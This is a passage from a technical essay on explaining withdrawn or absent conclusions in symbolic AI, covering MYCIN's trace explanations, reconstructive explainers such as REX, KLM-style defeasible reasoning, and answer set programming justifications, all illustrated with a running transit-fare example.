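Stanford researchers built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on identifying and treating bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge was stored as rules. Under one rule, a negative gram stain and a round shape (coccus) are strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strong the conclusion is when the conditions definitely hold.

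Doyle's truth maintenance system revised its beliefs as information was added or removed. MYCIN worked through a single consultation from the first question to the final advice, so its nearest equivalent to a withdrawn conclusion is a diagnosis it ruled out. Its answers about such diagnoses were unusually good for their time. But dissatisfaction with its explanations started an argument that bears directly on withdrawn conclusions, about whether an explanation must come from the reasoning that produced the result or whether a second program may compose a better one afterwards.

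### Up and down the chain

MYCIN reasons backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that could identify it and checks their conditions. If a condition is unknown, finding it out becomes a new goal, and MYCIN tries more rules or asks the doctor. It records this search in a history tree. Each node records a goal, the questions asked, the rules tried, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed.

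In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands for reading this tree, WHY to move up it and HOW to move down. In their example, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN answers that knowing this will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is working on, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. A second WHY gives the next goal up, the organism's identity. The doctor then asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). MYCIN cites Rule 27, which supported that value at 0.8 and a rival value at 0.2. For the gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

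MYCIN produces these answers by translating the rule it used into English. The rules consist of about 60 kinds of building block, each with an English template, so editing a rule also changes its explanation. In Doyle's system, a programmer could attach any wording to a justification, and nothing kept the wording consistent with it.

The protection covers the rules but not the program that applies them. Explaining why MYCIN never tried a rule requires knowing how its interpreter selects rules. Scott and colleagues built that knowledge into separate routines, each answering one kind of question, and none of them reads the interpreter's code. If a programmer changed how the interpreter selects rules and forgot to update the routines, MYCIN would keep describing the old procedure. Explanations of missing conclusions depend heavily on this knowledge, so they have a weaker guarantee than explanations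 of conclusions the program reached.

### Why not streptococcus?

After a consultation, the doctor can type questions in English. In one example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus as the first organism.

MYCIN identifies the type of question by matching its wording against about 50 patterns. Because this question is negative, the program looks for every way it could have reached the missing conclusion. It searches the rules about an organism's identity for those that can conclude streptococcus, and finds only Rule 33. MYCIN reports that the rule did not succeed and lets the doctor ask why. The doctor types 33 and learns that the rule's second condition, that the organism is a coccus, "was already known to be false", so the program never tried the rule. The doctor then asks why the organism is not a coccus. MYCIN answers that the organism is definitely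 a rod, which excludes every other shape.

This explanation is faithful to the rules and to the steps the program took. It also corrects the question, because "rule out" suggests that MYCIN considered streptococcus and then rejected it, when the program never got as far as trying the rule for it. But MYCIN puts "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" in the same class as "Did you consider that it might be a bacteroides?", so the doctor has to work out from the details whether the organism was rejected or its rule was never tried.

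The opening reply, that none of the relevant rules succeeded, covers several situations. A rule may have failed when the program tried it, the program may have skipped it because a condition was already false, or there may never have been a reason to try it. In another example, the doctor asks why MYCIN did not need to determine whether the organism was a contaminant. The program lists six rules that would have required this information and reports that none succeeded. The doctor has to ask about Rule 159 to learn that it failed at its first condition, because it requires a suspicion of one particular bacterium and there was none.

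For conclusions it did reach, MYCIN kept something close to a dated history. When asked how it had concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules and the certainty after each: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. It also gave, for each figure, the number of the last question it had asked before drawing that conclusion. Any rule that counted against *E. coli* would have appeared in a separate column with its own question number.

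Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example that shows how useful such a record is. MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor answers no. MYCIN then uses one rule to conclude that Smith is not immunosuppressed and another to conclude that Smith has not received corticosteroids, both with complete certainty. As a result, a rule that links steroids to meningitis from *E. coli* and two other bacteria does not apply.

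Later the doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. It replies that the condition was already known to be false and, when asked how it knew, cites the second rule and question 23. "Known" is an overstatement, since the program never asked about steroids. A doctor who forgot about them when answering the general question can find the mistake by following MYCIN's answers back to question 23. A smoother explanation of why *E. coli* was not suspected might never lead the doctor to that question.

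### Reasons that the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. The program could show students which rules applied, but not why anyone should believe them. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained none of this causal chain, so if a doctor had asked why it dropped tetracycline, it would have given the child's age as the reason.

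Other missing reasons concern order. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. A rule about alcoholism has a lower number than the rule about steroids, so the program tries it first, for no medical reason. Within a rule, though, the author chose the order of the conditions. The steroids rule checks that the infection is meningitis before it checks that the meningitis is bacterial, following a strategy that nobody recorded.

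Some conditions in MYCIN's rules are there only to spare the doctor pointless questions. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition, which Clancey calls a screening clause, assumes that minors are not alcoholics. Suppose a 16-year-old patient drinks heavily. The rule fails on age, and a faithful trace gives age as the reason. The doctor may take this to mean that alcohol does not raise the risk of infection at 16, when the condition is really based on a social generalisation that is false of this patient. The trace is accurate but still misleads, because MYCIN's rules do not mark which conditions are medical and which are there for convenience.

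Clancey doubts that the experts had reasoned through all the missing steps and merely failed to write them down. When researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The justification of a rule is therefore not a lost part of the trace. Adding the facts about teeth makes the explanation more useful, but the program did not reason from those facts, and perhaps the expert did not either.

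A justification can also be helpful without being true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey notes that it still helps students remember the rule.

### Fidelity to the program's own knowledge

William Swartout put the missing reasons into the system before it ran. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe his program XPLAIN, which he designed to improve the explanations of an adviser on the heart drug digitalis. Swartout supplied a causal model of the subject and a set of principles for reasoning about it. An automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs, turned these into the expert system and recorded each step from a general goal to a specific operation. XPLAIN's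 explanations draw on this record. In such a system, the deeper reason given for a rule is one the automatic programmer used to write it, not just one that fits it.

Moore and Paris, who worked with Swartout on a later framework called Explainable Expert Systems, turned the idea into a general requirement in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991). They call it fidelity, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. To ensure this, the explainer has to compose its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. They reject text that a programmer writes in advance, because the system will change and nobody can guarantee that the text will still match it.

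An explainer can meet the requirement and still reshape the material a lot. One of their systems advises programmers on improving Lisp code, and recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two. The explainer selects the one that matters for making the code easier to maintain, which is that SETF works on more kinds of variable. If the user does not know the technical term for these variables, it adds a definition. The explainer chooses which facts to present and in what order, but every fact comes from the adviser's own knowledge.

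An explanation can draw on the system's knowledge and still be unfaithful to the system's steps, as with the two fare engines that check Ada's pass and registration in different orders. Moore and Paris do list an execution history among the sources that an expert system must provide.

This kind of fidelity takes extra effort to build. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that builders of expert systems were slow to adopt such frameworks. The builder has to write out abstract knowledge, which the framework then compiles into working rules. This can look like a lot of work for no clear purpose to someone who mainly wants correct answers.

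### How REX builds its account

In a 1988 workshop paper, Michael Wick, William Thompson and Cécile Paris distinguished the line of reasoning, by which a system reaches its conclusion, from the line of explanation, by which it presents that conclusion to someone. Paris also co-wrote the fidelity requirement, so one can accept the distinction without giving up on fidelity. In MYCIN, the line of explanation is an excerpt from the line of reasoning. But in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson argue that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and bring in further knowledge, which makes explaining a separate problem for the program to solve.

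Their prototype, REX, works in stages, according to Lacave and Díez. The expert system first solves the problem in its usual way and produces a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass on. An explanation module then searches its own body of knowledge for concepts that connect and justify those clues, and another module puts the result into English. Barzilay and colleagues add that the expert system itself stays unchanged, and that REX builds a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached.

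The conclusion is fixed before the search begins, so REX looks for a good route to it and not for a better conclusion. How closely the route follows the original reasoning depends on the filter. If the filter passes many clues, the account has to include much of what the expert system did. If it passes only the data and the conclusion, the module can connect them in any way its knowledge allows.

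Clancey's chapter contains similar accounts that can be compared with MYCIN's own reasoning. He describes a program that restates MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The account of alcoholism below paraphrases that program's output, and the account of the white cell count follows an expansion Clancey worked out himself.

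| Evidence | MYCIN's reasoning | Rebuilt account |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is an alcoholic | One rule leads directly to *Diplococcus* | Organisms from the mouth and throat can get into the lungs, and the patient's defences are weak |
| The white cell count is below 2.5 | One rule leads directly to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* | A low count is a form of weakened immunity, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause infection, and these three are of that kind |

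The rebuilt accounts are easier to understand and more informative, but MYCIN used a single step in each case, which did not involve the lungs or the patient's immunity. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, reports a distinction between explaining something in the world and explaining the steps behind a decision. The accounts in the table are good explanations of how people get meningitis, but they would be false if a program presented them as the steps by which it reached its diagnosis.

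### The argument for rebuilding

The argument for reconstruction is that ordinary users cannot follow a trace, that human experts reorganise their reasoning when they explain it, and that an explanation can depart from the original reasoning and still be valid.

The claim about traces has good support, though mostly from the experience of people who built these systems. Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) points out that a trace may include variable names from the code and rules that exist only for bookkeeping or speed. A novice also gets the same trace as the system's designer. Lacave and Díez add that a coherent argument is very hard to get out of a long chain of rules.

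However, a program can make a trace readable without replacing it. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a program that scores each concept in a chain of reasoning for complexity and importance. Their example is a chain of seven links from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. The program tells a user who claims an expertise of 3 out of 10 that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, it adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

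The program's short version may omit a step that later fails, as with the check of Ada's address, but it adds no concept or reason that was missing from the full chain. The difficulty of reading traces is therefore a reason to edit them, and rebuilding the explanation needs further justification.

Citing research by Ericsson and Simon, Wick writes that experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem. When someone asks them to explain, they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, for instance from textbooks. Clancey's hesitant physicians fit this description well. Wick suggests that the freedom to draw on other knowledge may be partly responsible for the high quality of human explanations.

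This is a convincing account of people, but a weak reason for programs to do the same. Experts fill gaps because their memories are incomplete, whereas MYCIN had its history tree. If "quality" means that listeners find the explanations good, then by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it is evidence only of plausibility. Programs can usefully copy the way experts begin with something familiar and leave out the dead ends. The Lisp adviser adapts its explanations to the user in much this way and still gives the system's own reasons.

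The claim about validity is true if "valid" means that the conclusion follows from the facts and sound knowledge of the subject. Rebuilding can even improve the reasoning. Wick suggests that a hypothesis deserves more confidence when several methods support it, and that trying to justify rules learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed.

A valid explanation can also hide a faulty rule. Suppose someone mistypes the age limit in the tetracycline rule as 80 instead of 8, and the program refuses the drug to a 60-year-old who is also allergic to it. A trace gives "the patient is under 80" as the reason, and any doctor who reads it will see the mistake. A program that searches for a valid line of reasoning from the patient's data to the refusal will find the allergy instead, unless the filter forces it to account for the age. The explanation and the refusal are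 then both medically correct, but the faulty rule remains in place for later patients.

Barzilay and colleagues object to REX on practical grounds. Its explainer has to find causal chains much as the expert system did, so someone must build similar reasoning twice. They propose a separate representation for explanation, which the expert system fills in while it reasons. They tried this with a system that advises on computer security. It could explain, for example, that a site needs a certain defence because the defence blocks illegal logins, which could otherwise lead to a corrupted data file.

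This avoids a second round of reasoning, but someone still decides in advance what the explanations can include. In the security adviser's reasoning, the relation between a defence and the damage it prevents has five parts, including the set of damages that negate the defence. The corresponding relation in the explanation has only the defence and the damage. If the adviser withdrew a recommendation because something had negated the defence, that relation could not include the reason.

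### A valid reason that did not act

Suppose the transport office adds an explainer like REX to its fare engine, and Ada asks on Friday evening why she lost her discount. The filter passes on the pass, the lapsed registration and the result. The explainer's own knowledge includes two facts that are not in the engine: the city pays for the discount out of local taxes, and employers pay for the travel of staff with passes. It could build an account from either. It chooses the taxes and produces this:

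"The city funds the discount from local taxes, so only registered residents can have it. Your registration has lapsed, so you pay the full fare."

This explanation is the wrong answer to Ada's question, because the pass ended her discount on Tuesday, three days before the registration lapsed. Everything in it is still true, and the conclusion follows. Ada also learns the purpose of the rule, which she would not have learned from Doyle's record or a MYCIN trace.

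Wick's article reports that participants in a 1993 workshop concluded that, with traditional techniques, the method a system used to solve its problem is mainly useful for comparative explanations, such as what-if and why-not. A question about a withdrawal is comparative, as when Ada asks what changed between Monday and Tuesday. The workshop also concluded that reconstruction could make access to the original method unnecessary for some classes of user. That may be true for a user who only wants to know whether Friday's fare is correct, but to answer Ada, the explainer needs at least a record of the change.

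The office could require the filter always to pass on the change that triggered the withdrawal, with its date, and require the account to run through it. Ada would then read:

"Your employer issued you a pass on Tuesday. Employers pay for the travel of staff who have passes, so your discount ended that day. Your registration has since lapsed, so you would now have to renew it as well as give up the pass to get the discount back."

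This explanation is still rebuilt, because the engine has no information about who pays for what. It is faithful to the event but not to the engine's steps. A rebuilt explanation can correctly account for a withdrawal as long as the explainer must include what caused it.

### What people do with a contradiction

Ada might well accept the wrong version. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning From Inconsistency to Consistency*, studied how people respond when a fact contradicts something they had concluded. In one example, participants were told that if someone pulls the trigger, the gun fires, and that someone pulled the trigger, but the gun did not fire. The smallest change of belief would be to reject one of the first two statements, but participants favoured an explanation instead. When they ranked several possibilities by probability, they tended to rank a cause together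 with its effect first, such as that a careful person had unloaded the gun and there were no bullets in it. They ranked this above the cause alone, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2011), in *The Need to Explain*, compared explanations with minimal rejections of one of the statements. Participants chose the most probable response in one experiment, ranked the responses in another, and estimated the probability of each in a third. In all three, they judged explanations more probable than rejections.

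Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, tested the same preference against formal theories of belief change. In three user studies, participants either received an explanation for an inconsistency or had to think of one. They consistently preferred to revise their beliefs in line with the explanation, even when this meant changing more than consistency required. The AGM tradition, by contrast, generally treats needless loss of belief as a fault.

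If readers behave this way, a message that only cancels Monday's discount will not satisfy Ada. She will look for a cause, and if the office does not give one, she may settle on the lapsed registration herself. The preference also helps a rebuilt explanation succeed whether or not it is faithful, because participants in these experiments judged how probable or acceptable an explanation seemed and had no program's record to check it against. In the later *Hidden Conflicts* (2012), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people who had explained an inconsistency then found it harder to detect. Once Ada accepts that the lapse explains her fare, she may be less likely to notice that she was already paying the full fare on Wednesday.

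## Rational closure and the explanation of exceptions

The fare rule gives a resident the discount unless she holds a pass. Someone has to foresee every such exception and write it into the rule. Around 1990, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor developed an approach that avoids this, known as KLM after their initials. Someone writing a KLM knowledge base enters "birds typically fly" and, separately, "penguins typically do not fly", and the program works out which statement overrides the other. It withdraws conclusions by setting aside general statements, sometimes more of them than necessary.

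KLM is a list of properties that a reasonable method should have, and several methods have them. One property, rational monotonicity, allows new information to overturn a conclusion only if the information was itself unexpected. If a reasoner believes that birds typically fly, and does not believe that birds are typically not green, it must conclude that green birds typically fly. Learning that a bird is a penguin can overturn the conclusion that it flies, because the reasoner expects a bird not to be a penguin.

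In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor (1992) defined a cautious method called rational closure and proposed that any reasonable system should reach at least the same conclusions. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) focuses on the KLM framework because it has well-defined properties and efficient algorithms, including rational closure.

### Ranking four statements

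Take a knowledge base with four statements:

- Penguins are birds.
- Birds typically fly.
- Birds typically have wings.
- Penguins typically do not fly.

The statement that penguins are birds is strict, meaning it allows no exceptions. The program ranks the other three statements in rounds, by how specific they are. In each round it reads "typically" as "always" and checks whether the things each statement is about could exist.

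In the first round, birds can exist, since a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin fits all four statements. No penguin can exist, because it would have to fly as a bird and also not fly as a penguin. The two statements about birds therefore get rank 0, and "penguins typically do not fly" goes on to the next round. Without the bird statements, penguins can exist, so it gets rank 1. The strict statement has infinite rank, and the program never discards it.

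| Rank | Statements |
|---|---|
| ∞ | Penguins are birds |
| 1 | Penguins typically do not fly |
| 0 | Birds typically fly; birds typically have wings |

To answer a question about penguins, the program starts with all four statements and checks whether penguins could exist. If not, it discards the entire lowest remaining rank and checks again. Here it discards rank 0 and stops. It then applies classical logic to the remaining statements, that penguins are birds and that they do not fly, from which nothing follows about their wings.

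The same test can be put as a comparison of ranks. The rank of a description is the number of ranks the program must discard before something could fit it. The program concludes that A's are typically B's if

rank(A) < rank(A and not B).

(The program also does so if A has infinite rank, meaning that no A could exist.) Penguins have rank 1 and flying penguins have rank 2, so penguins typically do not fly. But wingless penguins have rank 1, the same as penguins in general, so the program does not conclude that penguins have wings.

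Now suppose the program's only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird. It concludes that Tweety flies and has wings. When we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws both conclusions. It now concludes that Tweety does not fly, but it concludes nothing about wings, so the new fact rebuts the first conclusion and only undercuts the second.

The program can also lose both conclusions if the knowledge base starts with only the first three statements. It then concludes that penguins fly and have wings, and adding "penguins typically do not fly" removes both. The explanations that researchers have defined for rational closure use only the current statements and the question, so, like Ada's file on Friday, they cannot show which way the program lost the conclusions.

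### Why Tweety does not fly

In classical logic, a justification is a minimal set of statements from which a conclusion follows. Everett (2021), in *Explanation for KLM-Style Defeasible Reasoning*, shows that applying this definition to defeasible reasoning can pick out statements the program didn't use. Suppose there are also special penguins, which typically do fly. One minimal set that yields this conclusion contains the statements that special penguins are typically penguins, penguins are typically birds, and birds typically fly. But the program discards the last two when it reasons about special penguins. It draws the conclusion from the statement that special penguins typically fly.

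In the master's thesis *Explanation For Defeasible Entailment*, Chama avoids this mistake by letting the program discard ranks as usual and then looking for justifications only among the remaining statements. Everett calls the result a weak justification. For Tweety, it consists of one statement, that penguins typically do not fly. This is faithful to the final step of the reasoning, but a reader who was told earlier that Tweety flies does not learn that the program discarded the reason for that conclusion, "birds typically fly", or why it did so.

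Everett also considers a stricter definition, which Gerhard Brewka and Markus Ulbricht proposed, called strong explanation. A strong explanation is a set of statements that yields the conclusion both by itself and in combination with any other statements from the knowledge base, and no smaller set may do so. If the question is only whether penguins fly, the single statement about penguins passes this test. The program's input, however, describes Tweety as both a bird and a penguin. Without "penguins are birds", neither "penguins typically do not fly" nor "birds typically fly" is more specific than the other, so the program discards both and concludes nothing. The strong explanation therefore has to include "penguins are birds".

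This addition gives the statement about penguins precedence, but the strong explanation still omits the statement that the program set aside. *Propositional Defeasible Explanation* (Morris, 2021) defines a "minimal rank establishing set" to provide an explanation that captures the ranking. For Tweety, this is the smallest set of statements that by itself gives flying penguins a higher rank than penguins have in the full knowledge base. It contains every statement except the one about wings.

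| Explanation | Statements | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Weak justification | Penguins typically do not fly | "Tweety doesn't fly because penguins typically don't." |
| Strong explanation | The same, and penguins are birds | "Tweety doesn't fly because penguins typically don't. Penguins are a kind of bird, so what is typical of penguins takes precedence." |
| Minimal rank establishing set | The same, and birds typically fly | "Birds typically fly, and penguins are birds. But penguins typically don't fly, and that takes precedence because it is more specific." |

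The words "takes precedence" are not in any of the sets. Whoever writes the English has to add them from knowledge of how the algorithm works, as the programmers of MYCIN's explanation routines did. Chama left translation into English to later work but gave a sample for the special penguins. According to the sample, two minimal subsets support the conclusion, but only one is valid because the program had to discard statements that the other needs. Unlike a weak justification, the sample includes the fact that statements were discarded, but it would puzzle the readers Chama hoped to help, who have no background in logic.

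A strong explanation can also be less faithful than a weak one. In one of Everett's examples, a single statement is that penguins are typically vertebrates and typically do not fly, and another is that birds are typically vertebrates. "Penguins are typically birds, and birds are typically vertebrates" then counts as a strong explanation of why penguins are vertebrates, although the program discarded the statement about birds. Splitting the statement about penguins in two disqualifies this explanation. Everett also found no efficient way to compute strong explanations, and considers weak justification the closer counterpart of the classical kind. Weak justification is the safer guide to which statements produced the present belief, but it doesn't fully explain a withdrawal because it leaves out the belief that the program gave up.

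### The missing wings

Wings are harder to explain, because the program has not replaced the old conclusion with a new one. In Chama's example, the answer to "Do penguins have wings?" is no, and the set of justifications is empty. Chama explains in words that the program has discarded "birds typically have wings". The thesis also suggests explaining a negative answer by finding statements that imply the opposite. This works for flight but not for wings, because no statement implies that penguins lack them. "No" means only that the conclusion does not follow, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that penguins have no wings.

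The thesis contains a small example of an unfaithful account. It reports that the program stops at rank 2 on this question, which would mean it had also discarded "penguins typically do not fly". The algorithm as printed stops at rank 1. The set of justifications is empty either way, so a reader cannot detect the error from the answer.

A faithful explanation of why the program no longer believes that Tweety has wings might read:

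"Birds typically have wings, and Tweety is a bird. But Tweety is also a penguin, and penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. The program therefore set aside all its general statements about birds, including the one about wings, which was not part of the conflict. It draws no conclusion about whether Tweety has wings."

A more pleasant explanation would be:

"Tweety is a penguin. Penguins swim instead of flying, so they have flippers and not wings."

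The explanation about flippers does not match the program's reasoning, though it is shorter and sounds like biology. The knowledge base contains nothing about swimming or flippers, and the program does not infer that Tweety lacks wings. The biology is also wrong, because a penguin's flippers are its wings. Everett makes the same mistake in remarking that the missing conclusion is no problem in this case because penguins do not have wings.

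Changing the knowledge base shows which explanation is faithful. If someone deletes "birds typically fly", the program again concludes that penguins have wings, although nothing about their limbs has changed. If someone adds "birds typically have feathers", the program does not conclude that penguins have feathers. A reader could predict both results from the faithful explanation, but neither from the one about flippers.

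Lehmann and Magidor knew that rational closure behaves this way, and defended it with an example. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure does not conclude that Jon is blond. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, someone can add that statement to the knowledge base. But if the program had assumed that Jon was blond, and only half of short Swedes turned out to be, nobody could correct the knowledge base. It can only hold statements about what is typical, and "short Swedes are typically not blond" would be false.

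This is a good argument for caution when traits may be related, as height and hair colour might be. It is less convincing for penguins, because being unable to fly is a poor reason to doubt that a bird has feathers. Lehmann (1995), in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, traces the disagreement to two meanings of "birds fly". The first is that typical birds fly, which implies nothing about a bird that is atypical in any respect. The second is that one should presume a bird flies unless there is evidence against it. Lehmann considers rational closure correct for the first meaning. Someone who wrote "birds typically have wings" with the second meaning in mind would want the program to still conclude that penguins have wings.

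### Keeping the wings

For the presumptive meaning, Lehmann defined another method, lexicographic closure. It counts how many "typically" statements a possible case violates at each rank, and compares cases starting with the highest rank. Two penguins that do not fly, one with wings and one without, compare as follows:

| Case | Violations at rank 1 | Violations at rank 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin with wings | 0 | 1 (birds typically fly) |
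| Penguin without wings | 0 | 2 (both statements about birds) |

The winged penguin violates fewer statements, so the program concludes that penguins typically have wings. A penguin that flies would violate a statement of rank 1, which outweighs any number of violations at rank 0. Rational closure compares cases only by the highest rank of statement each one violates, so it treats penguins with and without wings as equally normal.

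Morris computes the same result by removing single statements instead of whole ranks. The program can remove either of the two statements of rank 0, the one about flying or the one about wings. If it removes the one about flying, "penguins are birds" and "birds typically have wings" imply that penguins have wings. If it removes the one about wings, the conflict over flying remains, and classical logic then allows any conclusion about penguins. Morris's weak justification for lexicographic closure has a part for each option. The part that contains the conflict doesn't help explain why penguins have wings, but it shows why the program could not keep "birds typically fly", which is information that weak justification for rational closure lacks.

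Everett describes another method, relevant closure, that also keeps the conclusion that penguins typically have wings. It finds the minimal sets of statements that make penguins impossible and discards only statements that occur in them. "Birds typically have wings" occurs in none, so it stays. The program thus uses an explanation of the conflict to decide what to discard, and could show that explanation to a reader. Its disadvantage is that relevant closure lacks some of the KLM properties.

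Lexicographic closure has disadvantages too. Rational closure needs a number of consistency checks that grows at most with the square of the number of statements. Lexicographic closure may have to consider a very large number of subsets, and Lehmann calls rational closure a "quick and dirty approximation" to it. The conclusions of lexicographic closure also depend on how people write the knowledge base. In one of Lehmann's examples, adapted here to transport, the trains typically run and the buses typically run. If the program is told that the trains have stopped, it still concludes that the buses run. Someone then adds that the buses typically run if and only if the trains do, which the program had already concluded from the other two statements. When the trains stop, the program can keep either this statement or the one about buses, but not both, so it withdraws its conclusion that the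 buses run. A faithful explanation would have to tell the reader that the program withdrew this conclusion because someone added a statement that the program had already concluded.

### Ada's library card

Suppose the city's offices share a knowledge base that uses rational closure. Under its rules, registered residents typically get the fare discount and typically may borrow library books, but those with an employer's pass typically pay the full fare. When Ada, a registered resident, gets a pass from her employer, the program correctly withdraws the discount, but it also withdraws the conclusion that she may borrow books.

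A faithful explanation would be: "You had a right to borrow books as a resident. Your new travel pass makes you an exception to the discount rule, so the program set aside all its general rules about residents." Ada and the clerk who receives her complaint will see at once that this is a bad reason for her to lose her library card. The clerk can add a rule that pass holders typically may borrow books, or ask for a method that removes only the conflicting rule.

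The office could instead tell her that employers who issue passes usually provide books for their staff. If Ada believed this, she might not complain, and the next resident to get a pass would lose library access in the same way.

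## Answer set programming and the explanation of an absent conclusion

When rational closure withdrew the conclusion that the penguin has wings, there was no statement to cite, because nothing had replaced that conclusion. Answer set programming has this difficulty with every conclusion it withdraws. Programmers describe a problem in rules, using "not" for exceptions, and a program called a solver works out which simple statements, or atoms, hold. The solver returns a list of these atoms, and after a withdrawal the conclusion is missing from the new list.

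People use answer set programming for tasks such as planning, diagnosis and product configuration. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys 15 ways of explaining the method's results.

### Stable models

The fare rule becomes a program of two lines:

discount ← resident, not pass
resident ← not lapsed

Under the second line, Ada counts as a resident unless the office has recorded a lapse. Friday's lapse therefore adds a fact, whereas in the earlier version of the example it removed a premise.

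"Not pass" holds if the program cannot derive *pass*. What a program can derive thus depends on what it cannot derive, and Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz dealt with this in 1988 by checking guesses. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, describe the check. Guess a set of atoms M. Delete every rule that has "not a" among its conditions for some atom a in M, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. What is left of the program P is its reduct:

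P^M = {head(r) ← pos(r) : r ∈ P and neg(r) ∩ M = ∅}

Here head(r) is the conclusion of rule r, pos(r) its ordinary conditions, and neg(r) the atoms that follow "not". The reduct contains no "not", so applying its rules until nothing new follows gives all its consequences. If these consequences are exactly M, then M is a stable model, also called an answer set.

| Day | New fact | Reduct | Stable model |
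|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | discount ← resident; resident | resident, discount |
| Tuesday | pass | resident; pass | resident, pass |
| Friday | lapsed | pass; lapsed | pass, lapsed |

Someone who guessed on Tuesday that Ada still had the discount would get the same reduct as in the table. The discount does not follow from that reduct, so the guess fails.

A program can have several stable models, or none. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, a manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and it is a musician unless the manager sells it. The manager sells the donkey in one stable model, and the donkey is a musician in the other. The rule "x unless x", which Doyle's truth maintenance system mislabelled, has no stable model.

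### Why absence is harder to explain

A tool can explain why an atom is present by citing just one rule whose conditions all hold. To explain why an atom is absent, it has to show that every rule that could yield the atom fails, as with an "out" node in Doyle's system.

It is even harder to explain why atoms are absent when they depend on each other in a circle. Take the rules "t if u" and "u if t". The reduct yields neither atom, because each rule can apply only after the other has. The two offices that each listed Ada's address because the other did were in this position. Both atoms are absent because no rule from outside the circle supports either one, so an explanation has to treat them together. Saying that t is absent because u is, and u because t is, would be true but not enough, since the two rules would be equally satisfied if both atoms were present.

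### Graphs of reasons

Pontelli and colleagues explain an atom with a graph called an off-line justification. Each atom in the graph has a plus if it is present and a minus if it is absent, and arrows lead to the atoms that account for this. Arrows from a present atom lead to all the conditions of one rule that applies. Arrows from an absent atom lead to a minimal set of failed conditions that includes at least one from every rule for that atom. A path ends at ⊤ if it reaches a fact, at ⊥ if it reaches an atom that no rule can yield, and at "assume" if it reaches an atom that is assumed false without explanation.

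| Day | Graph for Ada's discount |
|---|---|
| Monday | discount⁺ → resident⁺ → lapsed⁻ → ⊥, and discount⁺ → pass⁻ → ⊥ |
| Tuesday | discount⁻ → pass⁺ → ⊤ |
| Friday, one graph | discount⁻ → pass⁺ → ⊤ |
| Friday, another graph | discount⁻ → resident⁻ → lapsed⁺ → ⊤ |

A simple template could turn Tuesday's graph into "Ada has no discount because she holds an employer's pass". On Friday there are two graphs, each proving that the discount is absent. Neither contains both obstacles, because the set of failed conditions must be minimal. Pontelli and colleagues outline a procedure that finds such a set by picking an arbitrary failed condition from each rule it still has to cover. A tool that shows only one graph may therefore give Ada either the pass or the lapse as the reason, much as Doyle's system did after a restart.

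The graph for a present atom must not lead back to that atom through ordinary conditions. For absent atoms, Pontelli and colleagues allow such loops and consider them unavoidable, so the graph for t leads to u and back to t. The graph is correct, but reading each arrow as "because" produces an explanation that never ends.

Another problem, raised in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014), is that these graphs include every intermediate step, so the graph for a conclusion of a large program can be too big for people to understand.

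### Proofs that start from the question

Most answer set solvers compute a whole stable model, but s(CASP) starts from a question and looks for a proof, much as MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) uses the proof as the explanation.

To prove that something is absent, s(CASP) needs rules for absence, which it derives from the program. These are called dual rules. For the fares they are, in simplified form:

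not discount ← not resident
not discount ← resident, pass
not resident ← lapsed

The condition "resident" in the second line is logically unnecessary, since a pass is enough to block the discount. The condition reduces how much s(CASP) has to search and keeps it from proving the same absence twice.

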